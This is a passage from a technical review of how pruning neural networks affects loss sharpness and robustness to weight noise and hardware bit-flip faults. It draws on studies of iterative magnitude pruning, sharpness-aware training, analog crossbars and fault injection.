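| | 95% | 6,340 | 758 | 2,997 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 107 | 67 | 70 |
| | 95% | 171 | 79 | 62 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 231 | 119 | 159 |
| | 95% | 411 | 226 | 190 |

With ordinary training, the trace rises by 15% to 78% in all four cases when sparsity increases from 90% to 95%. This step removes half of the surviving weights, so the average curvature per surviving weight rises by a factor of 2.3 to 3.6. The effect on noise tolerance is smaller. Adding absolute noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each surviving weight should raise the loss of the CIFAR-10 ResNet20 by about 0.078 at 90% sparsity and 0.089 at 95%.

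The table has no row for a dense network, so it doesn't show whether 1,556 is high or low for ResNet20. Extrapolating the trend between 90% and 95% back to zero sparsity would be unreliable, because sharpness need not change steadily with pruning. In McDermott and Parhi's data, the average curvature of IMP networks went up at 60% sparsity and down at 90%.

Bain saw the opposite trend in his plots. He pruned LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 in 35 rounds, removing 10% of the remaining weights per layer each time, until about 3% were left. As IMP went on, the plotted surfaces became flatter and shallower, although the networks remained about as accurate as the dense one. He also pruned LeNet-5 at random to the same sparsities. These networks were consistently flatter than the IMP ones, but by the end they were 16 percentage points less accurate. With 4.2% of its weights left, a randomly pruned network had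 an almost level surface, which Bain calls a "gradient desert", where slopes are so small that training stalls.

### Two ways to look flat

The randomly pruned networks illustrate a general problem with sharpness, which is that a network can look flat because it has learned very little. Take a network that decides between two classes, and let $p$ be the probability it gives to the correct one. It calculates $p$ from a single score $z$, and its loss on an example is $-\log p$. For a ReLU network without normalization layers, the curvature of this loss along one weight $w$ is

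$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

The first factor measures the network's uncertainty. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, where the network is guessing, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and only 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so a large dense network that fits all its training examples with great confidence will tend to look flat. The second factor measures how strongly the weight affects the score. It is small for most weights in a network that barely responds to its input, so such a network can also look flat, even though its uncertainty is at the maximum.

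If pruning sets every weight in a three-layer network to zero, the network gives the same answer to every image. A signal needs a nonzero weight in every layer to get through, so changing only one or two weights doesn't affect the output. All second derivatives with respect to the weights are therefore zero, and the network is flat by this measure even when noise is applied to the pruned weights too.

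As pruning continues, sharpness should therefore rise while the network loses confidence on the training examples, then fall once it stops responding to them. The rise in Sakamoto and Sato's traces fits the first part of this prediction, and Bain's random networks fit the second. Nobody has measured both the rise and the fall in one network with the same method, so this remains a conjecture.

Bain's IMP networks are harder to explain, because they became flatter without losing accuracy. He trained with a very large batch size of 9,600 and plotted the loss on 250 test images, while Sakamoto and Sato measured training loss. A plotted surface may look shallower because the loss is lower further out, rather than because the curvature at the centre is lower, and it is hard to tell which without Hessian values. A sharpness comparison is also fair only between networks with similar loss, and the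 widest gaps in Bain's plots are between networks with very different losses.

### The same sparsity, reached differently

Tartaglione, Bragagnolo and Grangetto (2020), in *Pruning artificial neural networks*, found that two networks with the same number of weights differed in sharpness, which suggests that sparsity alone does not cause it. They measured sharpness at a more extreme sparsity than any of the other studies. They used LOBSTER, a gradual method that removes weights during training according to their local contribution to the loss, to prune 99.57% of LeNet-5 on MNIST, leaving about 1,850 weights. They then compared the result with a network whose surviving weights they had reset to their starting values and trained again.

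The gradually pruned network had lower training loss and made slightly fewer errors on unseen images than the one-shot network. It also sat in a narrower minimum, with larger Hessian eigenvalues. Tartaglione and colleagues describe this as a comparison of gradual and one-shot pruning, but they seem to have used LOBSTER's mask for both networks. If so, both networks have the same 1,850 connections, and their minima differ only because training reached them differently.

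They infer that such narrow minima are hard to reach, and that this is why retraining from the starting values fails at high sparsity. This inference is less certain than the measurement, because they chose LeNet-5 on MNIST, where retraining nearly matched gradual pruning, so the failure they want to explain barely occurs in their example. They also did not correct the eigenvalues for the scale of the weights, and smaller weights can make a minimum look sharper. The gradually pruned network may have had smaller weights, since the total input to each of its units was smaller on average.

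They also recorded how predictably each unit was on or off for each class of digit. Single units were about equally predictable in the two networks, but the joint behaviour of pairs was less predictable in the gradually pruned network, which suggests that groups of its units specialised less in particular digits. Someone trying to label parts of the network by digit would probably find the narrower solution harder to describe, although it classified slightly better.

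### Why the learning rate matters

The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum training can settle in. Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature $\lambda$ and training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. Each step moves the weight by $\eta$ times the slope, which multiplies its distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so the weight overshoots the minimum by more each time. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 20 with a learning rate of 0.1, or below 200 with a rate of 0.01. Real training uses random batches and often momentum, which change these limits, but higher learning rates still require flatter minima.

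This matters because the original form of IMP, which resets the surviving weights to their initial values, needs a small learning rate on deeper networks. Many of the winning tickets that researchers have examined could therefore have settled in sharp minima because of the learning rate rather than their sparsity. Sakamoto and Sato tested the learning rate's effect at fixed sparsity. In a 90%-sparse ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the small learning rate gave a sharper minimum and 89.1% accuracy, while the large one gave a flatter minimum and 86.3%. The flatter network also had a higher training loss, so part of its flatness may again come from fitting the training data less well.

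Winning tickets may require a small learning rate because they exist only in sharp minima, which a large learning rate can't reach. Or the small learning rate may be necessary for another reason, and sharpness is a side effect. Sakamoto and Sato tried to distinguish between these explanations by keeping the small learning rate and training for flatness directly.

### Training sparse networks to be flat

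At each training step, SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) first moves the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, which is approximately the worst change of that size. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and uses that gradient to take its step. This produces a network whose loss stays low even when its weights are shifted slightly in a harmful direction. NVRM is similar but targets the average case, lowering the expected loss under random weight noise. Sakamoto and Sato applied both methods only to the weights that survived pruning.

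SAM cut the trace of the 90%-sparse ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 from 1,556 to 365, while accuracy rose from 89.1% to 89.6%. In a 99%-sparse VGG16 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.0%, and the plotted minimum was again flatter. So winning tickets can lie in much flatter minima than ordinary training finds. Poor learning doesn't explain the flatness here, because accuracy also improved.

NVRM's results are more informative about sparsity itself. With ordinary training, the trace rose between 90% and 95% sparsity in all four cases. With NVRM, it fell slightly in three cases and rose by about a fifth in the other, so the total curvature hardly changed even though half of the remaining weights were removed. SAM's results are less regular, with one large fall and three rises. Sakamoto and Sato picked the value of $\rho$ that gave the best test accuracy, so this irregularity could be due to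 $\rho$ differing between rows.

When they added a penalty for moving far from the initial weights, IMP found a winning ticket even at the large learning rate. A penalty on the size of the weights did not have this effect. A small learning rate therefore seems to help IMP by keeping the weights close to where they started, even though it also permits sharp minima. Combining SAM with the large learning rate didn't produce winning tickets, which also suggests that a lack of flatness wasn't the obstacle.

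For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, changing the training method changed the Hessian trace by a factor of four, while going from 90% to 95% sparsity changed it by 15%. Architecture mattered more than either: at 90% sparsity, VGG16's trace was about a fifteenth of ResNet20's. Over this range, sparsity has a fairly small effect on total curvature, and the training method can cancel it.

Two gaps in the evidence prevent a stronger conclusion. Sakamoto and Sato didn't report traces for dense networks trained with SAM, so dense networks might benefit from it even more. The traces also aren't corrected for the scale of the weights. In a network with batch normalization, larger weights can lower the trace without changing the outputs. SAM may favor larger weights because it perturbs them by a fixed distance, which matters less when they are large. Some of the drop from 1,556 to 365 could therefore come from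 a change of scale, which wouldn't protect the network against noise proportional to the size of its weights.

Bair and colleagues built the search for flatness into pruning with AdaSAP, introduced in 2023. According to Lee and colleagues in *SAFE*, the method gives a trained network more sharpness-aware training, with larger perturbations on the weights judged least important. This should reduce the damage when pruning removes those weights. It is less clear that it makes the network less sensitive to changes in the remaining weights, because the loss can be steep along those even if it is flat along the weights to be removed.

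SAFE trains with SAM while a penalty pulls the network towards the nearest one with the permitted number of weights. It updates this target every few dozen steps, so the weights approach sparsity gradually and the final pruning step changes little. Lee and colleagues compared SAFE with ADMM, an older method that uses the same kind of penalty but doesn't optimize for flatness. On a small digit classifier at 90% sparsity, SAFE reached a visibly wider minimum than ADMM, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was lower.

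This measurement is limited evidence about extreme sparsity because it has no dense comparison and 90% sparsity is mild for a network of this kind. Frankle and Carbin's digit classifier kept its accuracy with under 4% of its weights. SAFE is more accurate than ADMM at higher sparsities. At 99.5%, ResNet-20 reached 79.6% on CIFAR-10 with SAFE and 73.7% with ADMM, while VGG-19 reached 93.6% with SAFE and 88.5% with ADMM. But Lee and colleagues reported curvature only for their digit classifier, and their robustness tests changed labels and images instead of weights. So it isn't known how much of the gain at 99.5% comes from a flatter minimum.

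SAM also doesn't make up for a poor pruning schedule. Lee and colleagues added it to iterative magnitude pruning and raised the sparsity in equal steps to 99.5%. Accuracy was 13.8%, barely better than guessing. When they removed weights quickly at first and slowly near the end, accuracy was 73.7%. SAM is evidently one of several factors, and at extreme sparsity the timing of pruning can matter far more.

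### Sharpness also depends on which weights survive

McDermott and Parhi's masks from distilled data show another influence. Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few artificial images per class, designed so that training on them has a similar effect to training on the originals. McDermott and Parhi replaced the 5,000 real images in each CIFAR-10 class with between one and 50 artificial ones. They ran IMP on these to choose the mask, then reset the surviving weights and trained them on real images as usual.

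At 90% sparsity, the diagonal Hessian entries of the network with a distilled-data mask had a standard deviation of 0.0354, close to the dense network's 0.0350. The figure for the ordinary IMP network, which had the same number of weights, was 0.0594. A network this sparse therefore need not have a wide spread of curvature. McDermott and Parhi suggest that IMP on real images keeps weights that record unusual examples, and that these weights make the loss sharper but easier to lower. However, the networks with distilled-data masks reached a higher training loss in these experiments, so they may look flatter just because they fitted the training data less well.

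The two kinds of mask were nearly independent in which weights they kept, even though they came from the same starting weights. McDermott and Parhi give no figure for the overlap, but two unrelated masks at 90% sparsity would share about a tenth of their surviving weights by chance. But the masks removed very similar proportions of each layer.

The choice of mask also affected whether repeated training runs ended in the same basin. McDermott and Parhi trained each pruned network twice from the same starting weights, showing it the images in a different order each time, and measured the loss along the straight line between the two results. The loss stays level if both runs ended in the same basin and rises in the middle if a barrier separates two different minima. With ConvNet-3 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-10 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, there was a barrier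 for the ordinary IMP networks but none for those with distilled-data masks. The dense networks also had a barrier, so ordinary pruning had failed to remove an existing instability rather than introducing a new one.

A mask from ordinary IMP doesn't determine a pruned network's final weights. Two runs with the same connections and starting weights can end in different minima because they see the training images in a different order. A description of the network based on one run's final weights may therefore not fit the other. Masks made with distilled data make the runs more likely to end in the same minimum, but they keep a largely different set of connections than IMP does.

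McDermott and Parhi also combined the two methods, pruning with distilled data for eight rounds, to 83% sparsity, and then continuing with ordinary IMP on real images. On subsets of ImageNet, the resulting winning tickets had a tenth as many weights as those found by IMP alone. They didn't measure the curvature of these final networks, which may have become sharp in the later rounds. But the sparsest tickets started from the flatter, more stable kind of mask, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extreme sparsity requires a sharp minimum from the start.

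## Random noise on the surviving weights

Researchers can estimate a network's sensitivity to small weight changes from the curvature of its loss, or measure it directly by changing the weights and seeing how much accuracy falls. Ordinary pruning both raises the share of weights that are zero and lowers the number that are not, so if a pruned network proves fragile in such a test, either change could be the cause.

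### Sparser networks with the same number of weights

To isolate the effect of sparsity, Timpl and colleagues raised it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They made each network larger, then removed enough weights to restore the original number. Their simplest network is fully connected, with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output). The original version has 128 hidden units and no weights set to zero, and the widest has 32,768 hidden units. On MNIST every version has about 100,000 nonzero weights, so the widest is 99.6% sparse. They widened two image networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, in the same way and trained all three designs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

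In the experiment, the surviving connections were chosen at random before training, and the mask stayed fixed. After training, noise was added to each surviving weight, with a standard deviation of 25% or 50% of that weight's size. This noise is heavy, and at 50% it changes the sign of about one weight in 44.

As sparsity increased, accuracy first rose and then fell at the extreme, both with and without noise on the weights. On MNIST, the easiest task, the rise came at lower sparsity. The accuracy curves had the same shape in tests with corrupted images and with images altered to deceive the network.

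Timpl and colleagues also report that the loss rose more slowly with noise in the sparse networks, so a better starting point may not fully explain why the wider networks did better under noise. This comparison is fairer than most because they stopped training when the loss fell below a set value or after 300 passes through the data, so the networks that reached the target had similar training losses when the noise test began. They present the results as curves, without figures for the size of the gain.

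They attribute the decline at extreme sparsity to loose connections between layers, and a rough calculation supports this. If the random mask removes the same share of every layer in the widest MNIST network, each hidden unit keeps about three of its 784 inputs and has only a 4% chance of keeping any of its ten outputs. About 31,500 of the 32,768 units then have no path to the output, so only about 5,000 of the network's 100,000 nonzero weights can affect the answer. The count of nonzero weights is therefore a poor measure of capacity when the mask is random and very sparse.

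Adding layers instead of widening them made this problem worse. Accuracy and noise tolerance were highest at fairly small depths, and VGG networks were hard to train at all once only about 10% of the weights remained. ResNets were less affected, probably because their skip connections carry signals past a layer.

### Is lost capacity to blame?

Timpl and colleagues conclude that compressed networks become fragile because they lose capacity, and that sparsity itself is harmless. Their experiment supports the claim about sparsity well, at least below extreme sparsity levels. They inferred the role of capacity by elimination, without varying capacity while holding sparsity fixed.

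The distinction is little reassurance to someone who prunes a network to interpret it, since that kind of pruning always removes capacity. For example, nobody widened the LeNet-5 with fewer than 1,500 weights to compensate. Even the sparsest fully connected network in the experiment had about seventy times as many nonzero weights. If Timpl and colleagues are right, the pruned LeNet-5 may well be fragile, but a dense network of the same capacity should be just as fragile.

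They also trained the enlarged network first and then deleted its smallest weights without retraining, which is closer to ordinary pruning. VGG11 improved slightly and then declined, sooner than with masks chosen before training. The fully connected network didn't improve, and on CIFAR-10 it got slightly worse. These results are weak evidence about noise, because deleting weights without retraining can badly damage a network before any noise is added.

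The size of that damage varies widely. Avendaño Muñoz, Cohen and Omidvar (2025), in *Stochastic Pruning for Neural Networks*, removed the smallest 90% of the weights from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell to 29.0%. Isik, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Compression for Noisy Storage Devices*, pruned the same architecture equally heavily on the same data, and accuracy was still 90.2%. The two groups trained their dense networks differently and may have distributed the pruning differently across the layers. Retraining brought the first network back to 89.6%, so most of its loss was reversible.

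Avendaño Muñoz and colleagues also found that adding absolute noise of 0.005 to the dense network before pruning raised the result from 29.0% to 80.9%. The noise also changed which weights survived, so this increase alone doesn't show that pruned networks benefit from noise. In a control experiment, they applied the original mask to the noisy weights, which amounts to adding noise to the weights that survive ordinary pruning. The ResNet18 then did no better than it had without noise.

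Noise during training has a clearer benefit. When Isik and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with small random changes to its weights, its accuracy was 95.0% after they removed 90% of the weights without retraining, compared with 90.2% after normal training. They suggest that deleting a small weight is a small change, so a network trained to stay accurate under noise also stays accurate after pruning.

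### Networks with 99%-sparse layers

Sulyok, Palla and colleagues tested much sparser networks in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026). Each network has three sparse layers of 1,000 units, each with 1% of its possible incoming connections, followed by a dense output layer. The sparse layers have about 27,800 weights in total, and the output layer has 10,000. They trained the networks on MNIST and three similar datasets, Fashion MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and EMNIST Letters.

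After each pass through the data, the method replaces a small share of the weakest connections with new ones. One version, random link regrowth (RLR), places the new connections at random. The other, CH3L3, places them where the pattern of existing connections makes a link most likely. CH3L3 learned faster, but the two reached nearly the same final accuracy, except on KMNIST, where CH3L3 was slightly more accurate.

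Sulyok and colleagues then damaged the trained networks in five ways, with no retraining.

| Change to the trained network | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random noise on the weights | Falls very fast |
| Shuffling weights of similar value within a layer | Falls slightly faster at first, then levels off higher than with noise |
| Removing the strongest connections first | Reaches its minimum after 1–5% are gone |
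| Removing connections at random | Falls gradually, reaching its minimum at about 80% |
| Removing the weakest connections first | Falls only slightly even at 80%, then steeply |

The noise had the same typical size for every weight in a layer, set as a multiple of the layer's average weight. Because the noise was absolute within a layer, it changed small weights much more than the relative noise that Timpl and colleagues used.

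Shuffling leaves the mask intact and changes only which connection has which value. Accuracy fell quickly, so the mask alone can't explain the network's performance. But the test is harsher than it sounds, because each group of shuffled weights spans a fraction of the layer's full range of values. A few very large weights stretch that range, so even a narrow group may contain a large share of the layer's weights.

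The last row of the table shows that the "99% sparse" network was far from minimal, since removing four fifths of its remaining connections caused little loss. Yet it was very sensitive to noise on all its weights at once. A network pruned almost to the point of collapse would have fewer weights it could spare, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would tolerate noise better or worse.

RLR networks withstood the removal of weak connections better on all four datasets, while CH3L3 networks withstood random removal slightly better on three and tied on the fourth. Sulyok and colleagues explain both differences by the distribution of weights. RLR networks have more weights between about 0.2 and 1, so they keep more large weights when the smallest are removed, but random removal also removes more weights that matter.

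The comparison under noise is unusable because they report in their results section that CH3L3 networks tolerate noise better on every dataset, but give RLR the advantage in their discussion. For shuffling, they report CH3L3 ahead on two datasets in one place and three in the other. Even if the reports were consistent, the comparison would be hard to interpret because RLR networks probably have a larger average weight, in which case they received more noise at the same setting.

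A more serious gap is that the robustness tests include no dense network. Sulyok and colleagues say that adaptive connections maintain robustness, but a dense network might lose accuracy just as fast under the same noise. Removing the largest 5% of its weights would presumably hurt it too.

They also disturbed all the layers together, which can hide a weak layer. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) instead examines noise tolerance one layer at a time, with a method called Walking Noise. The method would be worth applying to a heavily pruned network, because pruning often leaves some layers with far fewer weights than others, and a good average could conceal the failure of one such layer.

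### Analog hardware, where the noise is real

Some chips store weights as physical quantities instead of digits. An analog crossbar, for example, is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell's conductance (how easily current passes) represents a weight. Voltages on the rows represent the inputs, and the total current in each column gives a weighted sum. The stored values are never exact, so engineers who design these chips routinely deal with weight noise.

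The noise is partly absolute and partly relative, since large weights get more of it but zeros get some as well. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) uses a noise model fitted to measurements of phase-change memory, one of the main kinds of analog memory. In this model, the standard deviation of the programming error is about 0.26 microsiemens for a cell meant to hold zero and about 1.06 microsiemens for a cell at maximum conductance.

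Pruned weights can still add noise if the chip stores them. At 95% sparsity there are 19 zeros for every surviving weight. If all their inputs are equally strong, the variance of the zeros' combined error is $19 \times 0.26^2$, or about 1.3, while a surviving weight at maximum conductance contributes about 1.1. More than half of the noise variance would then come from the pruned weights. Leaving the zeros off the chip avoids this, and is the usual reason for pruning whole rows, columns or channels.

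Bhattacharjee, Bhatnagar and Panda (2022), in *Examining and Mitigating the Impact of Crossbar Non-idealities*, compared dense and pruned networks under simulated crossbar errors, including wire resistance and random variation between cells. They pruned each layer by 80% before training, dropped the empty rows and columns, and packed the remaining weights into small crossbars. The losses below are for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with 64 by 64 crossbars, while the reductions in crossbar count are for 32 by 32 crossbars.

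| What they pruned | Accuracy without errors | Reduction in crossbars | Accuracy lost to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.6% | none | about 21% |
| Whole channels and filters | 83.5% | 19.7 times | about 39% |
| Columns within crossbars | 83.3% | 4.3 times | about 24% |
| Rows within crossbars | 82.7% | 4.9 times | about 30% |

Every pruned network lost more accuracy than the dense one, although all four started with nearly equal accuracy. Pruning 50% instead of 80% made the drop smaller. The figures also fit the capacity explanation, since the channel-pruned network lost the most accuracy and kept only about a twentieth of the crossbars. Channel pruning leaves so few because removing a channel from one layer also removes the matching inputs of the next.

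But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a channel-pruned VGG16 beat the dense one on the largest crossbars, which they attribute to the dense network needing so many more crossbars. Two simple fixes also helped the pruned networks. Grouping columns with small weights together raised VGG11's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Limiting the size of the weights and training briefly under that limit put the pruned VGG11 about 6 points ahead of the dense network. That lead isn't evidence that sparsity helps, since they seem not to have given the dense network the same treatment. The improvements do show that large conductances cause much of the damage, and packing only important weights into a crossbar tends to produce more of them.

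Isik and colleagues found that noise affected dense and pruned networks almost equally. They studied only the noise from storing weights, with the arithmetic done digitally, and modeled it on measurements of a phase-change memory array, covering over 1,000 cells at each of 31 settings. With one cell per weight and no protection, the noise reduced a dense ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.1% to about 10%, no better than guessing. Averaging over many cells reduces the error, but it took 512 cells per weight to restore accuracy to 94.2%.

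They then improved the protection by storing each sign separately, stretching the small weights over more of the cell's range and giving extra cells to the largest weights, about one in 2,000 of the total. With an average of about one cell per weight, the dense network now reached 94.4%, a loss of 0.7 points. A ResNet-18 that they had pruned by 90% and retrained fell from 94.8% to 94.2%, a loss of 0.6 points.

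This is the best evidence here that pruning doesn't necessarily make a network more sensitive to realistic noise, though 90% sparsity is mild for a ResNet-18, which still has over a million weights left. The protection may also hide a difference that would appear without it. Still, the contrast with the crossbar simulation suggests that how a device stores the weights can matter more than whether the network is sparse.

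In *PRUNIX*, Al-shaarawy, Amirsoleimani and Genov (2022) trained networks for crossbars to about 85% sparsity, using a penalty that pulls weights towards the values the hardware can store. With 4-bit weights, this penalty gave 13% better accuracy than two standard penalties, but they report no dense network under the same errors.

*Topology optimization of random memristors for input-aware dynamic SNN* describes PRIME, a method that starts with random weights and learns which connections to keep. The weights are the conductances of memristors, which are memory cells with adjustable resistance. More programming noise degraded networks with conventionally tuned weights but left PRIME's performance unchanged. PRIME chooses connections to suit weights that are already there, so this result isn't evidence that it tolerates later changes. But it shows that a pruned network can work without each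 weight being set precisely, if training can choose the connections afterwards.

### Pruned from a large network, or small from the start

If lost capacity explains the fragility, a pruned network should be about as sensitive as an equally small network trained directly. The two differ at least in how easy they are to find. Avendaño Muñoz (2025), in *Impact of Local and Spatial Redundancy on Prunability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, argues that a large network seems essential for finding a good sparse solution but unnecessary for holding it. Frankle and Carbin's experiment also suggests this, since the same connections learned less well when their starting weights from the large network were replaced with new ones.

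It is less clear whether the two also differ in noise tolerance, but Isik and colleagues have a related result. They trained a slim ResNet-20 directly and also by distillation, in which a small network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one. Under storage noise, with one cell per weight and the same protection, the directly trained network's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.3%. The distilled network's fell from 92.9% to 88.6%, and that of a version distilled with noise on its weights fell only from 93.0% to 90.7%. All three have the same architecture and number of weights, so capacity can't explain the difference. Distillation from a larger network made the small one less fragile. Pruning might have a similar effect, although it passes on the large network's weights rather than its outputs.

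A network sparse enough for people to read is hard to compare directly with a dense network that has the same number of weights. A dense, fully connected digit classifier with one hidden layer needs 794 weights for each hidden unit, one for every pixel and every output. With 1,500 weights it could have only one hidden unit, far too few to tell ten digits apart reliably. A sparse network can spread the same 1,500 weights over many units, so it can be more capable with the same number of weights. A better control would be a small convolutional network, which reuses each weight across the image. It would be trained to the same accuracy as the pruned LeNet-5 and tested with the same relative noise.

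## Hardware faults in sparse networks

A hardware fault severely changes a few weights and leaves the rest alone, whereas noise shifts every weight a little. A memory cell may be defective from the factory, wear out with use, or change state when radiation strikes it. A weight can get stuck at zero or at another value, often the largest the cell can hold, whatever value the engineer stored. A bit flip turns a single 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0, in the binary number that encodes a weight.

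The harm from a bit flip depends on the number format and on which bit flips. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the last bit changes a weight by about one part in ten million, while flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.01 into roughly $3\times10^{36}$. If the weight is an 8-bit integer, a flip moves it by at most 128 steps out of 256, which limits the damage. The studies below use random faults. An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do far more damage with far fewer flips.

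### How often faults strike and what each one costs

Pruning reduces the number of weights that can fail, but it may also make each failure more harmful. If a network stores $k$ weights, each weight fails with a small probability $p$, and a fault does average damage $c$, the expected damage is about $kpc$. Suppose $p$ is 1 in 100,000. A network with a million weights will have 10 faults on average and will almost always have at least one. If pruning leaves 10,000 weights, the average falls to 0.1, and the network will have no faults about nine times in ten.

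Comparing the pruned and dense networks also requires knowing how likely each fault is to ruin the network. If any single fault ruins the pruned network, it fails about 9.5% of the time. The dense network fails equally often if each of its faults has a 1% chance of ruining it. Pruning away 99% of the weights therefore makes failure more likely only if it makes each fault more than 100 times as likely to ruin the network.

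The unit that adds up 100 weights of 0.01 and its pruned version, which has a single weight of 1, show how the damage depends on the kind of fault. Suppose each weight has a 1% chance of failing. In one case a failed weight becomes zero, and in the other it jumps up or down by 1 at random.

| | Dense: 100 weights of 0.01 | Pruned: one weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no fault | 37% | 99% |
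| Mean squared error, failed weights become zero | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Mean squared error, failed weights jump by 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

When failed weights become zero, the dense unit's mean squared error is a fiftieth of the pruned unit's. Both units have an average shortfall of 0.01, but the dense unit's error is nearly always small, while the pruned unit works perfectly 99 times in 100 and fails completely the other time. Squaring the errors makes these rare total failures count for more. When failed weights instead jump by a fixed amount, the dense unit does 100 times worse than the pruned unit.

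This is the same reversal that absolute and relative noise produce, because losing a weight causes an error as large as the weight itself, while a jump is the same size for every weight. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, found a similar reversal in CMAC, an early type of network that adds up a group of stored weights for each input. Increasing generalization, which in CMAC means that more weights share each output, made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at their maximum.

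### One fault at a time

Segee and Carter (1991) ran the earliest direct test of whether pruning reduces fault tolerance, and found that it didn't. In *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, they trained small networks to compute the sine of a number. One copy was trained normally, while an identical copy was pruned during training, using Mozer and Smolensky's method to remove the least relevant unit after every 500 passes through the data. After 30,000 passes, they set each weight to zero in turn and recorded how much the error rose. In the pair they plotted, the unpruned network had 180 weights and the pruned one had 62.

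The unpruned network was no more tolerant of losing a weight. Losing any one of several weights raised its typical error by at least 0.707, the typical size of the sine wave itself. Pruning had mainly removed small weights, and nearly every remaining weight had a close counterpart in the unpruned network. The remaining weights were slightly larger than their counterparts, and losing one raised the error slightly more.

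So the unpruned network had spare weights but little redundancy. Ordinary training reduces output errors, but it doesn't particularly favor spreading the computation so that any one weight can fail. Segee and Carter (1994), in *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks*, again concluded that neural networks don't inherently tolerate the loss of their parts. But Segee found in his doctoral dissertation that random intermittent faults during training could make networks much more tolerant. In one type of network, losing any single weight then either had no effect or slightly improved the result.

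The 1991 networks were tiny and only mildly pruned, keeping a third of their weights. In *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, Ribes, Malek and colleagues tested larger networks at about 90% sparsity and found that pruning made them substantially less tolerant of faults. They flipped one random bit in one random weight, choosing only among the remaining weights in pruned networks, and averaged the loss of accuracy over 1,000 trials. The figures below are for CaffeNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights. Its accuracy without faults was 81.2% when dense and 78.2% when pruned to 11.7% of its weights.

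| Layer with the fault | Points lost, dense | Points lost, pruned | Pruned loss × 0.117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 0.36 | 4.66 | 0.55 |
| Second convolutional | 7.31 | 14.91 | 1.74 |
| Third convolutional | 7.31 | 13.15 | 1.54 |
| Output | 10.39 | 40.50 | 4.74 |

A single flipped bit in the pruned network's output layer caused an average loss of 40.5 points, about four times the loss in the dense network. But this comparison is for one fault in each network, and if every stored weight is equally likely to fail, the pruned network will have only 11.7% as many faults. The last column adjusts for this, assuming that pruning was even across layers. After the adjustment, the pruned network loses fewer points than the dense one in three of the four layers.

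Even after correcting for its smaller number of weights, a pruned network can be more sensitive to faults than the original. In LeNet-5 with 4-bit weights, a bit flip in the output layer lowered accuracy by 17.8 points after pruning and had no measurable effect before. Multiplying that loss by the 12.1% of weights that remained still leaves about 2.2 points.

Ribes and colleagues also swapped pairs of surviving weights within a layer. In the pruned networks with rounded weights, swaps never caused an average drop of more than 0.55 points. A swap gives each weight a value that the layer already contained, whereas a bit flip can produce an unusually large one. The surviving weights therefore don't all need their exact values, and much of the harm from flips probably comes from the few that produce extreme values.

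Ribes and colleagues found that flipping a single bit in a network with 32-bit weights caused almost no loss of accuracy, whether or not they had pruned the network. They suggest that ReLU units and pooling layers block many of the huge values a flip can produce. The finding may not hold for other networks. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports on three pruned networks that also had 32-bit weights. When the top exponent bit flipped, the mean error rate was 51% in the network with ReLU units and about 20% in the two whose units had bounded outputs.

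Other recent studies also found that pruning makes each fault more harmful. *Fault Tolerance in Quantized and Pruned Convolutional Neural Networks* (Guillemé, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2025) found that networks become more sensitive to faults as they are pruned more heavily. In *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024), bit flips caused more errors in three networks after pruning, and the two most heavily pruned networks deteriorated most. Both this paper and the 2025 comparison of unit types note that a smaller network is also less likely to be hit by a fault.

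Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance*, measured both effects in networks intended for spacecraft. They removed whole channels from two image networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, in ten rounds with retraining, until a fifth of the channels remained. They then classified satellite images with 8-bit arithmetic and flipped one random bit during each classification, injecting 102,600 faults into each version. The flipped bit could be in an input, bias, running total or output as well as a weight. They assumed that the main memory had its own protection, so each fault lasted for only one classification.

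As the networks shrank, a bit flip became more likely to change the predicted class. But the smaller networks also finished sooner, because they needed less than a fifth of the original multiplications, so radiation had less time to cause a fault. For ResNet-18 the two effects roughly cancelled, so the estimated number of failures per hour stayed about level. This implies that the average fault became roughly five times as likely to change the answer. For MobileNetV2 the failure rate fell slightly. Even in the smallest networks, fewer than 0.3% of faults turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

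The shorter running time depends on the hardware. Removing a channel saves work on almost any chip, but many simple chips still multiply by zero where individual weights have been pruned. On such a chip, an extremely sparse network would run, and be exposed to radiation, for as long as the dense one. Bit flips during the multiplications by zero might often be harmless, though.

### Faults that land on pruned weights

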